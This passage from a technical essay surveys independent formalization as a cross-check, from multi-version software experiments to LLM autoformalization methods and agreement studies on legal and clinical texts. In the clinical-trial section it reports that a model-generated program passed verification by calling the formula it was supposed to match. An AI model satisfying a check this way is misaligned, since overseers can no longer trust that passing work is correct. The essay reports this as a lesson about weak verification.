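The Norwegian and Finnish programs shared two of the seven faults, and no other pair shared any. Those two teams used the same specification language but different programming languages, while the English and Finnish teams both used Fortran. This is what one would expect if people settle on a reading when they write the specification, before they start coding. Still, two faults are very little evidence. With three possible pairs of teams, both faults would fall on this particular pair by chance one time in nine.

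The counts also show what a project with only two teams would have missed. Each of the seven faults can be checked against three pairs of teams, which gives 21 combinations:

| What the two teams had written | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Neither had the fault | 5 |
| Only one had it, so a comparison could expose it | 14 |
| Both had it, so a comparison would miss it | 2 |

At least one team was wrong in 16 of these combinations, and a comparison could have exposed the fault in 14. That estimate is generous, because the seven would never have included a fault common to all three programs.

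The original comparison missed at least one shared fault. In a follow-up project, researchers compared early versions of the programs again, repairing them as they went. They then compared the repaired programs with the final versions from the first project, which everyone had considered perfect. Bishop reports that this exposed a fault common to the "perfect" programs, caused by an incorrect acceptance test. A test that every author must pass can therefore lead to the same mistake in each program, even if the authors never communicate.

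The follow-up also measured which faults made programs fail together. The researchers used versions of the English and Finnish programs with 15 and 13 known faults, and could switch on each fault separately. This gave 195 pairs, with one fault from each program. According to Simcox, about 80% of the pairs failed independently or nearly so, nearly 15% failed together, and 5% never failed together. Most of the pairs whose failures were strongly linked involved known common faults from the requirements, as Bishop explains, although error masking accounted for some of the others.

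These early versions still contained ordinary programming mistakes, so unlike the final programs, they let us compare coding errors with misreadings of the requirements. Two people's coding errors mostly had little to do with each other, but their misreadings often coincided. X-SPEX can't fully explain the shared misreadings, because the English team hadn't used it.

### Specifications in several languages

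Kelly and Avizienis had introduced diversity more deliberately in an experiment published in 1983. Programmers wrote 18 versions of one program from three specifications of the same requirements. One specification was in OBJ, a formal language that defines operations by equations, one was in PDL, a semi-formal language for describing program designs, and one was in English. The PDL specification was 73 pages long, while the programs averaged 300 lines.

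These are the programs whose 27% average failure rate Knight and Leveson cited against their critics. Groups of three failed on 20% of the same 100 test inputs. Those figures look like strong evidence of shared mistakes, but most of the disappointment comes from how bad the individual programs were. If three programs each fail on 27% of inputs independently, at least two of them fail on

3(0.27)² − 2(0.27)³ ≈ 0.18

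or 18% of inputs. Nobody tested the programs for independence. The averages also cover all 18 programs, so they don't show whether any of the three languages led to fewer misreadings.

The three specifications were not independent either. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes them as derived together, and one person wrote all three. If that person misunderstood a requirement, the mistake could pass into all 18 programs, and comparing the programs would not reveal it. Writing the specifications in different languages could at most reduce the mistakes programmers made when reading them.

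Ramamoorthy and colleagues used a procedure much closer to a modern cross-check. They took two specifications written independently in a formal language and checked mathematically whether they were consistent. This exposed faults, which they repaired before anyone wrote the programs. Fixing a fault at that stage keeps it out of every program built on the specification.

By 1990 Avizienis was recommending a similar approach, in which people write two specifications independently, in two formal languages, and test them against each other. He expected this to make specifications more dependable than any existing method could, but gave no measurements. Avizienis quotes an earlier version of the idea from Dionysius Lardner, who wrote in 1834 that the surest check on a calculation is to have "separate and independent computers" (by which he meant people) do it, preferably by different methods.

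Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculating engines, suggested in 1837 that a complicated formula could be rearranged in two distinct ways, with a separate set of punched cards for each. If the results agreed, he thought one could be "quite secure" of their accuracy. This check could catch a badly prepared card or a mistake in the rearrangement, but not a mistake in the formula itself, because both sets of cards came from it. Kelly and Avizienis's 18 programs had a similar limitation, since they all came from one person's understanding of the requirements.

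In the experiments Bishop reviewed, relatively formal notations reduced the faults caused by gaps and ambiguities. But he considered the value of writing several specifications uncertain, and warned that they might not be equivalent. He expected projects to use one good specification method unless somebody could prove the different specifications equivalent. That makes sense when several programs must agree in operation, because an unnoticed difference between specifications would cause trouble. But someone who writes several specifications to check whether a requirement has been understood is looking for those differences.

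The choice of formal language may also affect what people write. McVittie, Yamamoto and Kelly (1992), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Effect of Formal Specifications on Program Diversity*, examined nine versions of a communication protocol to study this. They cite experimental evidence that a language's syntax and semantics can have a large effect on the resulting program. But programs can look very different and still depend on the same misreading.

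### How separate authors come to share a reading

People who never meet can still influence one another through whoever answers their questions. Avizienis calls such routes "fault leaks". His examples include casual conversations, e-mail, flaws in a shared manual or course, and a faulty compiler that several teams use. To prevent leaks, he forbade direct contact between teams and had a coordinating team handle all questions in writing. The coordinators kept the messages so that, if two versions turned out to contain related faults, somebody could try to trace how the mistake had spread.

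The coordinators could answer only the team that had asked or send the answer to everyone. If they answer only that team, the others have to interpret the unclear passage on their own, and some may misread it. Sending the answer to everyone avoids this, but if the answer is wrong, all the versions will have the same error, and a later comparison will lack the disagreement that could have revealed it.

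The number of questions teams ask about a text can show how clear it is before anyone has finished formalizing it. In the NASA project with 20 programs, teams asked an average of 150 questions each, and the coordinator became overloaded. In the later experiment by the University of Iowa and Rockwell, the average was 11. Bishop attributes the near-identical faults in the NASA programs largely to misunderstandings of the specification or of the problem. After acceptance testing, the Iowa programs had no faults that came from the specification. The projects also differed in other ways, including much more extensive testing at Iowa, so the number of questions is at best a warning sign. Questions also reveal only the passages that somebody noticed were unclear, because a person who sees only one reading of an ambiguous sentence has no reason to ask about it.

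In the flight-control experiment at UCLA, the two shared faults that Bishop counts as related to the specification came from problems in communication, not from the programmers' reasoning or the difficulty of the problem. Illegible text caused one, and a failure to act on a change to the specification caused the other. The researchers changed their procedure to prevent both. Someone who gives formalizers a scanned page, or sends a correction after they have started, risks similar faults.

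### A speed limit as a program

Legal texts are a useful test because they are written for people to apply, not machines. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti chose one of the simplest rules they could find, the speed limit. They asked 52 programmers to automate its enforcement, using speeds that a car's sensor had recorded during an hour-long commute.

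Robohub's *We Robot conference 2 law as algorithm* reports that the experiment found that even a rule against speeding calls for unexpected decisions. Speeding is a strict-liability offence, so a driver who voluntarily exceeds the limit is guilty whatever the reason, as Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* explains. The rule therefore seems easy to formalize, because a program only has to compare two numbers and doesn't have to judge anyone's intentions.

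One of those decisions was how to count offences. A police officer who stops a speeding driver normally writes one ticket, even if the driver has been over the limit for an hour, but a sensor produces a long series of readings. In a passage that Slashdot quoted, the researchers ask whether each reading above the limit is a separate offence, whether consecutive readings together make one offence, and whether the time spent speeding should affect the offence's severity.

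A small invented example shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose a sensor records a car's speed once a second on a road with a limit of 60 miles per hour. The car travels at 62 for 40 seconds, at exactly 60 for two seconds and at 63 for 60 seconds. Later there is a single reading of 61, and for the rest of the trip the car stays below 60. Let v(t) be the speed at second t. Two ways to count the offences are:

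every reading: the number of t with v(t) > 60

every unbroken run: the number of t with v(t) > 60 ∧ v(t−1) ≤ 60

The second formula counts only the moments when speeding begins. A third programmer might decide that runs less than ten seconds apart belong to the same offence. The table also shows what happens if each programmer mistakenly treats a speed of exactly 60 as speeding.

| What counts as one offence | Offences, correct comparison | Offences, with the slip |
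|---|---|---|
| Every reading | 101 | 103 |
| Every unbroken run | 3 | 2 |
| Runs less than ten seconds apart | 2 | 2 |

The choice of counting rule changes the result from 2 offences to 101, while the slip changes it by at most two. Under the third rule, this trip wouldn't reveal the slip. The first rule also makes the number of offences depend on how often the sensor takes readings. At two readings a second, it would give about 202 offences for the same trip, while the other two rules would give the same results as before.

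Anyone who knows that driving at exactly 60 is legal can see that the slip is wrong, but choosing among the counting rules requires knowing something about how the law is supposed to work, or making a new decision. Legislators may never have considered which rule to use, because human enforcement didn't require an answer.

Two programmers could also choose the same counting rule without having better grounds than the others. For example, several people might count every reading only because that program is the shortest to write. Their agreement would not show that a court would accept 101 tickets for one trip.

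### Slips, gaps and shared misunderstandings

The faults in these projects had three kinds of cause. Some were slips, where the author knew what was required but failed to do it, such as the two faults that the PODS teams introduced while making corrections and the many typing and coding errors in the 1986 experiment. Others came from gaps and ambiguities in the text, including most or all of the seven PODS faults and the problem of counting speeding offences. The rest were misunderstandings of the subject, as when several programmers mishandled the same geometry even though the specification was clear.

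Different people usually made different slips. Gaps sometimes led people to the same error and sometimes didn't, as with the seven PODS faults. In the reactor experiment with 104 faults, two of the three versions shared a fault in ten cases. Misunderstandings of the subject recurred most clearly in the 1986 experiment.

Bishop counts how many similar faults arose in four of the larger experiments, and how many versions the most widespread fault affected:

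| Experiment | Versions | Similar faults | Versions with the most widespread fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch interceptor, 1986 | 27 | 8 | 4 |
| NASA | 20 | 7 | 5 |
| UCLA flight control | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Iowa and Rockwell flight control | 12 | 2 | 2 |

No single mistake affected more than a third of the human-written versions in these experiments, so most of the authors avoided even the most common one. The UCLA figure of one third is only two programs out of six. The coding agents of 2026 look worse, since 16 of their 48 programs appear to have shared one set of failures.

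The UCLA figures also suggest that shared faults make up a larger proportion of the faults that remain after testing. Two of the 82 faults removed before acceptance were identical (2.4%), compared with two of the eleven found by later tests and inspections (18%). Knight and Leveson point out this difference in their reply to their critics. With so few faults, the difference could be due to chance, but it fits the pattern in PODS, where acceptance tests had removed the programming slips and left problems with the requirements.

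Authors who fail on the same case may give different wrong answers. Simcox describes further trials with the 27 launch-interceptor programs, in which researchers tested every group of three. When at least two programs in a group were wrong, two or more of them agreed on a wrong result 35% of the time. This rate is lower than the repeated vote on individual outputs had suggested. It resembles the error coincidence m, but it counts matching outputs on one input, whereas m counts formalizations that are equivalent on every input. Two programs that match on one input may differ on another, so m for whole programs could be even lower.

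Correct programs can give different outputs. Bishop notes that when two trains approach the same section of track, a signalling program can stop either one and let the other pass. A formalization can allow both outcomes, so comparing programs may exaggerate how much their authors disagree about the requirements. In the PODS follow-up, comparing the early programs with one another missed only two suspected faults. One was a numerical error small enough for the specification to allow, and the other was arguably correct on a reasonable reading of the text.

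Another group of students tried to detect faults by writing checks instead of new programs. Three students per program spent a week adding code to eight of the launch-interceptor programs to test whether their results were right. They wrote their first checks from the specification alone, before reading the program, so these checks were separate attempts to formalize parts of the same text. Altogether the students found just over half of the 26 known faults and six previously unknown ones. Simcox attributes only 20% of the detections to the checks written from the specification, 40% to reading the code, and 40% to checks written after reading it. The students also differed greatly in how well they wrote such checks, so the value of a second formalization depends a good deal on who writes it.

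## Does agreement among model-written formalizations pick out the correct ones?

A language model can easily formalize the same question ten or thirty times. Plurality voting then picks the largest group of equivalent attempts. Experiments since 2024 show that this works better than a single attempt, but on hard questions the largest group is often wrong. A method from 2026 has the model write in two different languages and accepts only results that match. The formalizations it accepts are right more often, but it leaves most questions unanswered.

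### Choosing the largest group

Li, Wu and colleagues introduced the method in *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (2024). They noticed that GPT-4 often wrote at least one correct formalization in ten attempts even when a single attempt failed. The success rate was 19.5 to 26.5 percentage points higher with ten attempts than with one, so choosing well among the attempts could improve accuracy considerably.

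One of their examples asks for the product of the recurring decimal 0.666… and 6, and gives the answer as 4. In four attempts, GPT-4 wrote the decimal as 0.66, 2/3, 2/3 and 0.6666. Only the two attempts with 2/3 are correct. To find such attempts automatically, they use five steps:

1. A model writes ten candidate formalizations of the question.
2. Automated provers compare the candidates in pairs. Two candidates count as equivalent if their assumptions are equivalent and their conclusions are too.
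3. Each candidate gets a score for the size of its group.
4. The model translates each candidate back into English, and a program scores how similar the translation is to the original question.
5. The candidate with the highest product of the two scores wins.

The provers also have to handle candidates that name their variables differently. If the conclusion is an equation, Li and colleagues introduce a new variable, here called d, for the difference between its two sides, and compare what each candidate implies about d. With 2/3, d is (2/3) · 6 − 4 = 0. With 0.66 it is −0.04, and with 0.6666 it is −0.0004. The two correct candidates therefore form a group, and each wrong one is in a group by itself.

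The trivial statement "4 = 4" also gives d = 0, so it would join the correct group. Theorems have the same problem, since any two true statements are equivalent. The back-translation score is meant to catch this, because "4 = 4" in English does not resemble a question about a product.

The table shows how often the winning candidate was correct on 400 school competition problems from the MATH collection. People checked these results by hand. The table compares them with GPT-4's own ranking of its ten candidates.

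| Difficulty | Problems | GPT-4's ranking | Largest group | Group size and back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 37 | 64.8% | 67.5% | 75.6% |
| 2 | 70 | 44.2% | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 3 | 91 | 48.3% | 57.1% | 53.8% |
| 4 | 91 | 26.3% | 34.0% | 40.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 111 | 24.3% | 24.3% | 27.0% |
| All | 400 | 37.5% | 42.0% | 45.3% |

Choosing the largest group of agreeing formalizations helped at every difficulty level except the hardest, where it made no difference. Even with both scores, more than half of the chosen formalizations were wrong. Across the study's five models, choosing the largest group improved accuracy on MATH by 2.3 to 8.6 points.

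On miniF2F, a set of 488 olympiad-level problems with reference formalizations, the combined method raised GPT-4's accuracy from 32.9% to 43.6%. The MATH figures are more trustworthy, because accuracy on miniF2F was measured with the same kind of equivalence check that formed the groups. A trivial candidate wrongly placed in the correct group would also have counted as correct.

Later work has used agreement to select training data. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (Hou, Erata and colleagues, 2026) uses a large model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to translate each text ten times into the input language of SMT solvers, and a solver groups the translations. If one group dominates, the method takes a translation from it. If the result is less clear, a language model chooses between the two largest groups. If the translations are scattered, the method tries to merge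 the two leading versions or drops the text. It then trains a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the selected translations, a process called distillation.

Training raised the small model's single-attempt accuracy on FOLIO, a set of short logic exercises, from 15.6% to 44.1%. Training on the large model's output without this selection gave 39.9%, so most of the gain came from imitating a better model, and about four points came from the selection.

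The same study tested voting directly, in a separate experiment with lower scores overall:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Random attempt correct | 13.9% | 24.1% |
| Largest group correct | 15.7% | 25.9% |
| One of the two largest groups correct | 17.6% | 30.6% |
| At least one of ten attempts correct | 17.6% | 31.5% |

Voting gained less than two percentage points over picking an attempt at random. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 108 exercises, which would make each gain two exercises. The row for the two largest groups is more encouraging. When the trained model produced a correct translation at all, it was nearly always in one of those groups, so a person who checked both would rarely miss it.

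Agreement was some indication of quality. A small model trained only on texts where the large model's outputs mostly agreed got 23.5% right in one attempt, against 18.5% for one trained on texts where they didn't. But this kind of training can also pass on a mistake that the large model makes consistently, so a later cross-check between the two models may find them agreeing on that mistake.

### Why more votes don't help

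When Dai and colleagues gave the list question to Qwen3.6-Flash, a small, fast model, thirty times, it wrote the permissive formula eight times and the correct one five times. More attempts would make the correct formula less likely to outnumber the permissive one, because voting finds the model's most common answer more reliably as the number of votes grows. If those counts reflect how often the model really writes each formula, the correct one would outnumber the permissive one in about 16% of new sets of thirty attempts, but in only about 0.3% of sets of 300.

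The incorrect attempts contained most of what the correct formula needs, including the definitions of a drop and of the last drop. A vote discards this information because it accepts or rejects each attempt as a whole. Dai and colleagues' method takes the attempts apart and reuses their pieces.

### Writing the question in two languages

Their method gives the model two small formal languages made for that one question. Both languages can express the same formulas, but their pieces fit together differently. They hope that a model is less likely to repeat its mistake if it has to work out the answer again from different pieces. This is a form of forced diversity in which a single model writes both formalizations.

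A small invented example shows how the languages work. Suppose the model has made two attempts, one permissive and one correct:

r = −1 ∨ (descent(r, a) ∧ last(r, a))

(r = −1 ∨ descent(r, a)) ∧ last(r, a)

A program cuts both formulas into pieces, using a different method for each language. The sign □ marks a gap that another piece has to fill.

| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
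| Pieces | A: r = −1 ∨ □ | P: r = −1 ∨ □ |
| | B: descent(r, a) ∧ □ | Q: □ ∧ □ |
| | C: last(r, a) | R: descent(r, a) |
| | D: □ ∧ last(r, a) | S: last(r, a) |
| | E: r = −1 ∨ descent(r, a) | |
| Permissive formula | A(B(C)) | P(Q(R, S)) |
| Correct formula | D(E) | Q(P(R), S) |

The permissive formula is a chain of three pieces in the first language but has four pieces and a branch in the second. The correct formula also has a different shape in each language, so a model can't translate its answer from one language to the other piece by piece.

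Both languages must be able to express every attempt, since nobody knows which attempt is correct. If the program had built the first language from the permissive attempt alone, that language would contain only A, B and C, and no combination of those gives the correct formula. Each attempt must also have a different shape in the two languages. Adding the piece "descent(r, a) ∧ □" to the second language would break this rule, because the permissive formula would then be a chain of three pieces in both.

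The full procedure has six steps:

1. The model writes ten formalizations in the ordinary input language of SMT solvers. These are the seeds.
2. A solver looks for two ways of cutting the first seed that give different shapes. The pieces from one cut go into the first language and the pieces from the other into the second.
3. For each further seed, the program reuses as many existing pieces as it can and cuts up whatever is left.
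4. After each addition, it checks whether the pieces now allow any seed to have the same shape in both languages. If they do, the program goes back and tries other cuts.
5. The model formalizes the question ten times in each language.
6. The program expands the pieces back into ordinary formulas, and a solver compares the results across the languages. The program accepts a formalization only if the solver proves it equivalent to one from the other language.

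Dai and colleagues call these "contrapuntal" languages, after the musical technique of combining independent melodies. They took the idea from the hypothesis that language shapes thought. The model can still write the permissive formula in both languages, so it takes an experiment to find out whether it does so less often. The method worked on the list question. Both languages gained a piece that kept the model from always allowing −1, and correct formalizations from the two languages matched.

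### How often the accepted formalizations were right

The main experiment used two sets of programming tasks. HumanEval+, which includes the list question, has 161 usable tasks, and LiveCodeBench has 175 harder ones from programming contests. The formalizers were GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash. Qwen3.6-Flash ran both with and without a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before answering.

Dai and colleagues compared their method with three others, each limited to thirty model responses per task. Direct generation keeps every valid formalization, voting keeps the largest group, and round-trip checking keeps a formalization if the model can translate it into English and back without changing its meaning.

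Neither set has reference formalizations, so they used tests to judge correctness. A formalization counted as correct if it admitted the outputs of a correct program and rejected wrong outputs from every buggy program in the test set. The solver sometimes ran out of time, so they required it to confirm at least 80% of the correct outputs and to reject none of them. The table gives the share of accepted formalizations that were correct, calculated for each task and then averaged over the tasks where the method accepted any.

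| Tasks and model | Direct | Round-trip | Voting | Two languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, GPT-5.4 mini | 19.7% | 21.6% | 23.8% | 47.5% |
| HumanEval+, Qwen3.6-Flash | 24.4% | 43.1% | 37.3% | 50.0% |
| HumanEval+, Qwen3.6-Flash, thinking | 37.4% | 59.5% | 51.1% | 76.2% |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.4 mini | 7.6% | 9.2% | 11.0% | 38.1% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-Flash | 9.9% | 20.4% | 23.8% | 42.9% |
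| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-Flash, thinking | 15.0% | 30.7% | 33.3% | 62.5% |

The two-language method did best in every row. Its lead over voting averaged about 23 points across all rows (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 38). The interval is wide because the method accepted something for only about fifteen LiveCodeBench tasks per model setting.

Its lead is smaller if every accepted formalization counts equally, regardless of task. On HumanEval+, the average is then about 67%, against 58% for voting. Under the stricter requirement that the solver confirm every correct output, round-trip checking was slightly ahead in one setting, by 70.6% to 68.8%.

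The figures for coverage, the share of tasks for which a method accepts something, explain why voting does so badly:

| | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one correct seed | 39.17% | 12.97% |
| Accepted by voting | 73.27% | 48.77% |
| Accepted by round-trip checking | 64.60% | 52.00% |
| Accepted by the two-language method | 29.81% | 8.76% |

Dai and colleagues treat the first row as an upper limit on how many tasks any of these methods can get right. Voting accepted a formalization for 73.27% of the HumanEval+ tasks. Subtracting the upper limit shows that it accepted a wrong one for at least 34% of all tasks, which is nearly half of its acceptances. On LiveCodeBench, the same calculation shows that at least 73% of its acceptances were wrong. Voting nearly always selects a candidate, so it will select one even when all of them are wrong.

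Multiplying coverage by the average share correct gives a rough idea of what each method delivers per hundred tasks:

| Per 100 tasks | Voting | Round-trip | Two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, right | 27 | 27 | 17 |
| HumanEval+, wrong | 46 | 38 | 13 |
| HumanEval+, nothing accepted | 27 | 35 | 70 |
| LiveCodeBench, right | 11 | 10 | 4 |
| LiveCodeBench, wrong | 38 | 42 | 5 |
| LiveCodeBench, nothing accepted | 51 | 48 | 91 |

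Voting finds more correct formalizations than the two-language method, but it also accepts far more wrong ones. It may be the better choice if a person is going to read every result anyway. The two-language method is safer when the results are used to check programs without review, though by these estimates about four in ten of the formalizations it accepts on HumanEval+ are still wrong.

The accepted formalizations also caught more bugs. Among those that admitted the correct outputs, the ones from Dai and colleagues' two-language method rejected 98.6% of the buggy HumanEval+ programs, while the best of the other methods rejected 92.8%. The gap was wider for LiveCodeBench, at 96.2% against 78.3%.

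### Did the languages separate the errors?

Dai and colleagues measured error coincidence, the share m of wrong pairs that are equivalent, to see whether the model repeated its mistakes less often.

| | Both in the ordinary language | One in each new language |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 25.23% | 21.88% |
| LiveCodeBench | 10.07% | 5.72% |

Error coincidence was lower on the harder tasks, perhaps because there are more ways to get a complicated question wrong. But agreement was no more trustworthy there, because the model was wrong so often. Only about 11% of the directly generated LiveCodeBench formalizations were correct. On a task with an error rate θ of 89% and an error coincidence m of 10%, one agreement multiplies the odds of an error by mθ/(1 − θ), or about 0.8, so it provides hardly any evidence that the formalization is correct.

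The new languages reduced error coincidence by 13% on HumanEval+ and 43% on LiveCodeBench, in relative terms. If nothing else had changed, the odds that an agreed formalization is wrong would have fallen by the same percentages. In the results above, those odds were about 56% and 68% lower than with voting, so something else must account for the rest of the drop, especially on HumanEval+.

The most likely explanation for the improvement is that the two-language method returns nothing unless it finds a match, whereas voting may pick a group with only two or three members out of thirty. The model may also write better formulas when it has ready-made pieces to work with. A useful test would apply the same rule to two separate batches of ordinary formalizations, accepting only what appears in both. The published comparisons don't include this test, so it is unclear how much of the improvement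 depends on the special languages.

The closest test is an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to see what it contributes. The researchers split the seeds at random into two halves, built one language from each, and dropped the requirement that the languages have different shapes. The share of accepted formalizations that were correct fell by 15% in relative terms, or by 34.5% when averaged over tasks, so having two different languages is not enough by itself. But a language built from half the seeds may be unable to express the right answer, as happened with the list question, so the drop doesn't show how much the difference in shape matters.

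Dai and colleagues also examined 216 failures of their method. About 84 were false acceptances, mostly on tasks where none of the seeds was correct. The wrong seeds for those tasks fell into fewer and larger groups than usual, which suggests that the model tended to repeat one misreading. Using different languages does little to help, because both are built from pieces of the same seeds. If every seed leaves out a necessary condition, neither language has a piece for it.

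In the other 132 failures, the method accepted nothing although it should have. In about 68 of these, the model wrote valid formalizations in both languages but the solver found no match, and in 38 of the 68 the solver had failed to decide at least one comparison. A faster solver might recover some of those. In about 45 cases, the model wrote nothing valid in at least one language, usually because of syntax or type errors, and in 19 the program found no suitable pair of languages. Some disagreements were more useful because they came from an ambiguity in the task itself.

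The method used about 1.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as voting and 2.5 times as many as round-trip checking. Most of the extra tokens came from longer prompts, which have to explain the new languages. Because the method also settles fewer tasks, it used a little more than twice as many tokens as voting for each HumanEval+ task it settled correctly.

These results come from small models, and a stronger formalizer would probably produce correct seeds for more tasks, which would help every method. The tests that define "correct" are also limited. HumanEval+ had fewer than five buggy programs per task on average, compared with nearly fifteen for LiveCodeBench, so a formalization that accepts other wrong outputs could more easily be counted as correct on HumanEval+.

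### Agreement on medical and legal texts

Programming tasks come with tests, but most texts that people want to formalize don't. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) uses the entry criteria of 96 clinical trials, such as limits on a patient's age or body mass index. One model writes the criteria as a formula. A second model, which sees the formula's variable names but not its limits, separately reads the same text and writes a program that decides whether a patient is eligible. A verifier then checks whether the program and the formula always give the same answer.

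With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, the two versions agreed on 59.3% of the texts that allowed a comparison. In 26.4% they set incompatible limits for the same quantity, and in the remaining 14.3% one version mostly lacked something that the other included. Agreement fell quickly as the criteria grew longer:

| Conditions in the formula | Texts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 42 | 78.6% |
| 4–7 | 36 | 52.8% |
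| 8 or more | 13 | 15.4% |

Small differences on single conditions can produce most of this decline. If two versions matched on each condition 89% of the time, they would agree completely on 79% of texts with two conditions and on about half of those with six.

The newer models, GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini, agreed less. They matched on only 34.4% of the texts and contradicted each other on 42.7%. We can't tell from this whether they were wrong more often, because nobody established the correct criteria. Their instructions also differed. The first model had to read the text literally and the second had to work out what the trial's designers intended, which makes disagreement more likely even when both do their task well.

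Maji also shows that a procedure can easily produce agreement that is not evidence of correctness. In an earlier version of the experiment, both models received the same list of facts already extracted from the text, so they could not read the text differently, and 50 of 52 programs passed at the first attempt. In the later version, one program passed because it called the formula it was supposed to match. GPT-4.1-nano, which generated the program, had found no limits in the text and included a comment to that effect.

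All of those models came from OpenAI. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, compared formalizers from nine companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Each model turned ten provisions of European Union law into a tree of conditions that ends in a yes or no, for example whether the law prohibits a certain use of AI. The models chose their own terms, so another language model first matched the conditions that meant the same thing. A solver then looked for cases where two trees gave different answers.

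Of the 360 pairs, 304 had enough matching conditions for a meaningful comparison, and roughly half of those were equivalent. Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with the others in 71% of its pairs and Qwen 3.5 in 32%. Vernie and Grabmair warn against reading this as a ranking of quality. A model that disagrees with the rest may have made more mistakes, or its formalizations may include something the others missed.

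The pairs with the fewest matching conditions were equivalent 97% of the time because the comparison covered so little of either tree that there was almost nothing to disagree about. An equivalence rate therefore means little without a figure for how much of each formalization was compared. The matching is also a weak point, because nobody measured how often the language model matched the right conditions.

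Comparing trees written by different companies' models exposed a mistake in an example about unfair contract terms. Under the directive, whether a term is unfair depends partly on whether the customer negotiated it individually. In the test case, a gym manager makes up a clause during the sign-up meeting and later can't prove that the customer negotiated it. The tree by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 classifies the clause as not unfair, because it also requires the gym to have drafted the clause in advance. The trees by Claude Opus 4.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 classify it as unfair, which Vernie and Grabmair consider the right answer.

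But the trees by Kimi and GLM-5.1 also shared a mistake. Both treat drafting in advance as part of the definition of a non-negotiated term, when the directive gives it only as one case in which the law assumes a term was not negotiated. Comparing the two trees could not reveal this mistake, even though different companies had trained the models.

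## What should be done when the formalizations disagree?

Two formalizations can differ because one formalizer made a mistake, because the question has two reasonable readings, or because the formalizers made different assumptions that aren't in the question. Sometimes the solver has failed to determine whether they differ at all. Each cause needs a different remedy, and one concrete case is often enough to identify the cause.

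### Causes of disagreement

If the formalizations disagree because one of them has a mistake, such as not saying when −1 is a correct answer to the list question, someone corrects that formalization, and the question can stay as it is.

If the question is ambiguous, both formalizers may have done their work well. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) found several ambiguities in an airline's refund policy. Under the policy, passengers may be entitled to a refund if their flight leaves at least five hours late, but it doesn't specify whether this includes passengers who took the late flight. If two formalizations disagreed on this point, changing one to match the other would hide the problem, because the policy needs another sentence to settle it.

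Formalizers who read the text the same way can still disagree because they make different background assumptions. *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, gives the example of parental leave for full-time employees with more than 12 months' service. The formal version stores the length of service in a variable called tenureMonths. If an employee writes "I've been working here for 2 years", one formalizer might set the variable to 24 and another to 2. Stating the unit in the glossary that all the formalizers use resolves this disagreement.

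When the solver runs out of time, it is not yet known whether the formalizations disagree. This sometimes happened with the two-language method of Dai and colleagues. One can allow more time, restrict the size of the inputs or try examples. It would be premature to ask the person who posed the question to clarify it.

### Turning the dispute into a question

A distinguishing example lets the asker settle a dispute without reading any logic, once somebody has described the case in ordinary language.

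| Disagreement | Question for the asker |
|---|---|
| Is −1 always acceptable, or only for lists without a drop? | For the list [1, 0], may the program answer −1? |
| Does the delay rule cover people who travelled? | A passenger took a flight that left six hours late. Can she claim a refund? |
| Is the length of service in months or years? | Someone has worked here for two years. Should the form show 24 or 2? |

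The asker's response also helps identify the cause. An immediate answer suggests a slip or an unstated assumption. If the asker has to think about it or consult a colleague, the question was probably ambiguous. The asker may also say that the case can never occur. The formalizers can then add an assumption that excludes it and compare their versions again. The versions may be equivalent in every case that matters.

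An answer about one case can rule out a formalization, but the surviving one may still be wrong about other cases, as happened twice when Monty asked about assertions for Java code. Each answer is therefore worth keeping as a test that later versions must pass.

### The empty word

Dai and colleagues describe a disagreement that a simple vote would have hidden. In the programming task HumanEval/154, a program receives two words and must report whether the first contains the second or any rotation of it. (The rotations of "abc" are "bca" and "cab".) The task doesn't define the result when the second word is empty.

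Formalizers can easily differ on this, as an invented pair of formulas shows. Let a be the word to search, b the word to look for, and rot(b, i) the word b with its first i letters moved to the end.

substring(b, a) ∨ ∃i (0 ≤ i < |b| ∧ substring(rot(b, i), a))

∃i (0 ≤ i < |b| ∧ substring(rot(b, i), a))

The two formulas are equivalent for any b with at least one letter, because rotating by 0 letters leaves b unchanged. If b is empty, the second formula is false because no i satisfies 0 ≤ i < 0, but the first is true because, by the usual convention, the empty word is a substring of every word.

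Qwen3.6-Flash, in thinking mode, first wrote 30 formalizations in the ordinary solver language, of which 22 were valid. The largest group, of 13, returned "true" for an empty word and "abc". A group of two returned "false", and the other seven each differed from all the rest. Voting would have chosen "true", which matches the benchmark's reference program, and nobody would have noticed the question of how to treat an empty word.

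In one of the two special languages, eight of ten formalizations gave "false", while in the other, all ten gave "true". Someone using only one of these languages would have seen strong agreement and had no reason to doubt the result. The pieces available in each language probably made one of the readings easier to write, so agreement within a language is weak evidence of what the asker wants.

Comparing formalizations across languages exposes the disagreement. Of the 100 possible pairs with one formalization from each language, 80 pair a "false" with a "true", compared with only 26 of the 231 pairs (11%) among the 22 ordinary formalizations. The asker then only has to decide whether the program should return true or false when the word to look for is empty.

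Dai and colleagues found this case while examining results by hand, and one case isn't enough to estimate how often a disagreement between languages points to an ambiguity. Their interpretation has some outside support, since all the models in an earlier study, SpecFix, also classified this task as ambiguous.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells a service that responds to disagreement in much this way. Automated Reasoning checks, part of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, test whether a chatbot's answer follows from a company's written rules, such as a staff handbook. Language models first turn the document into logical rules and a list of variables with descriptions. When a user asks the chatbot something, several models separately translate the question and answer into those variables, and an SMT solver checks the translated answer against the rules.

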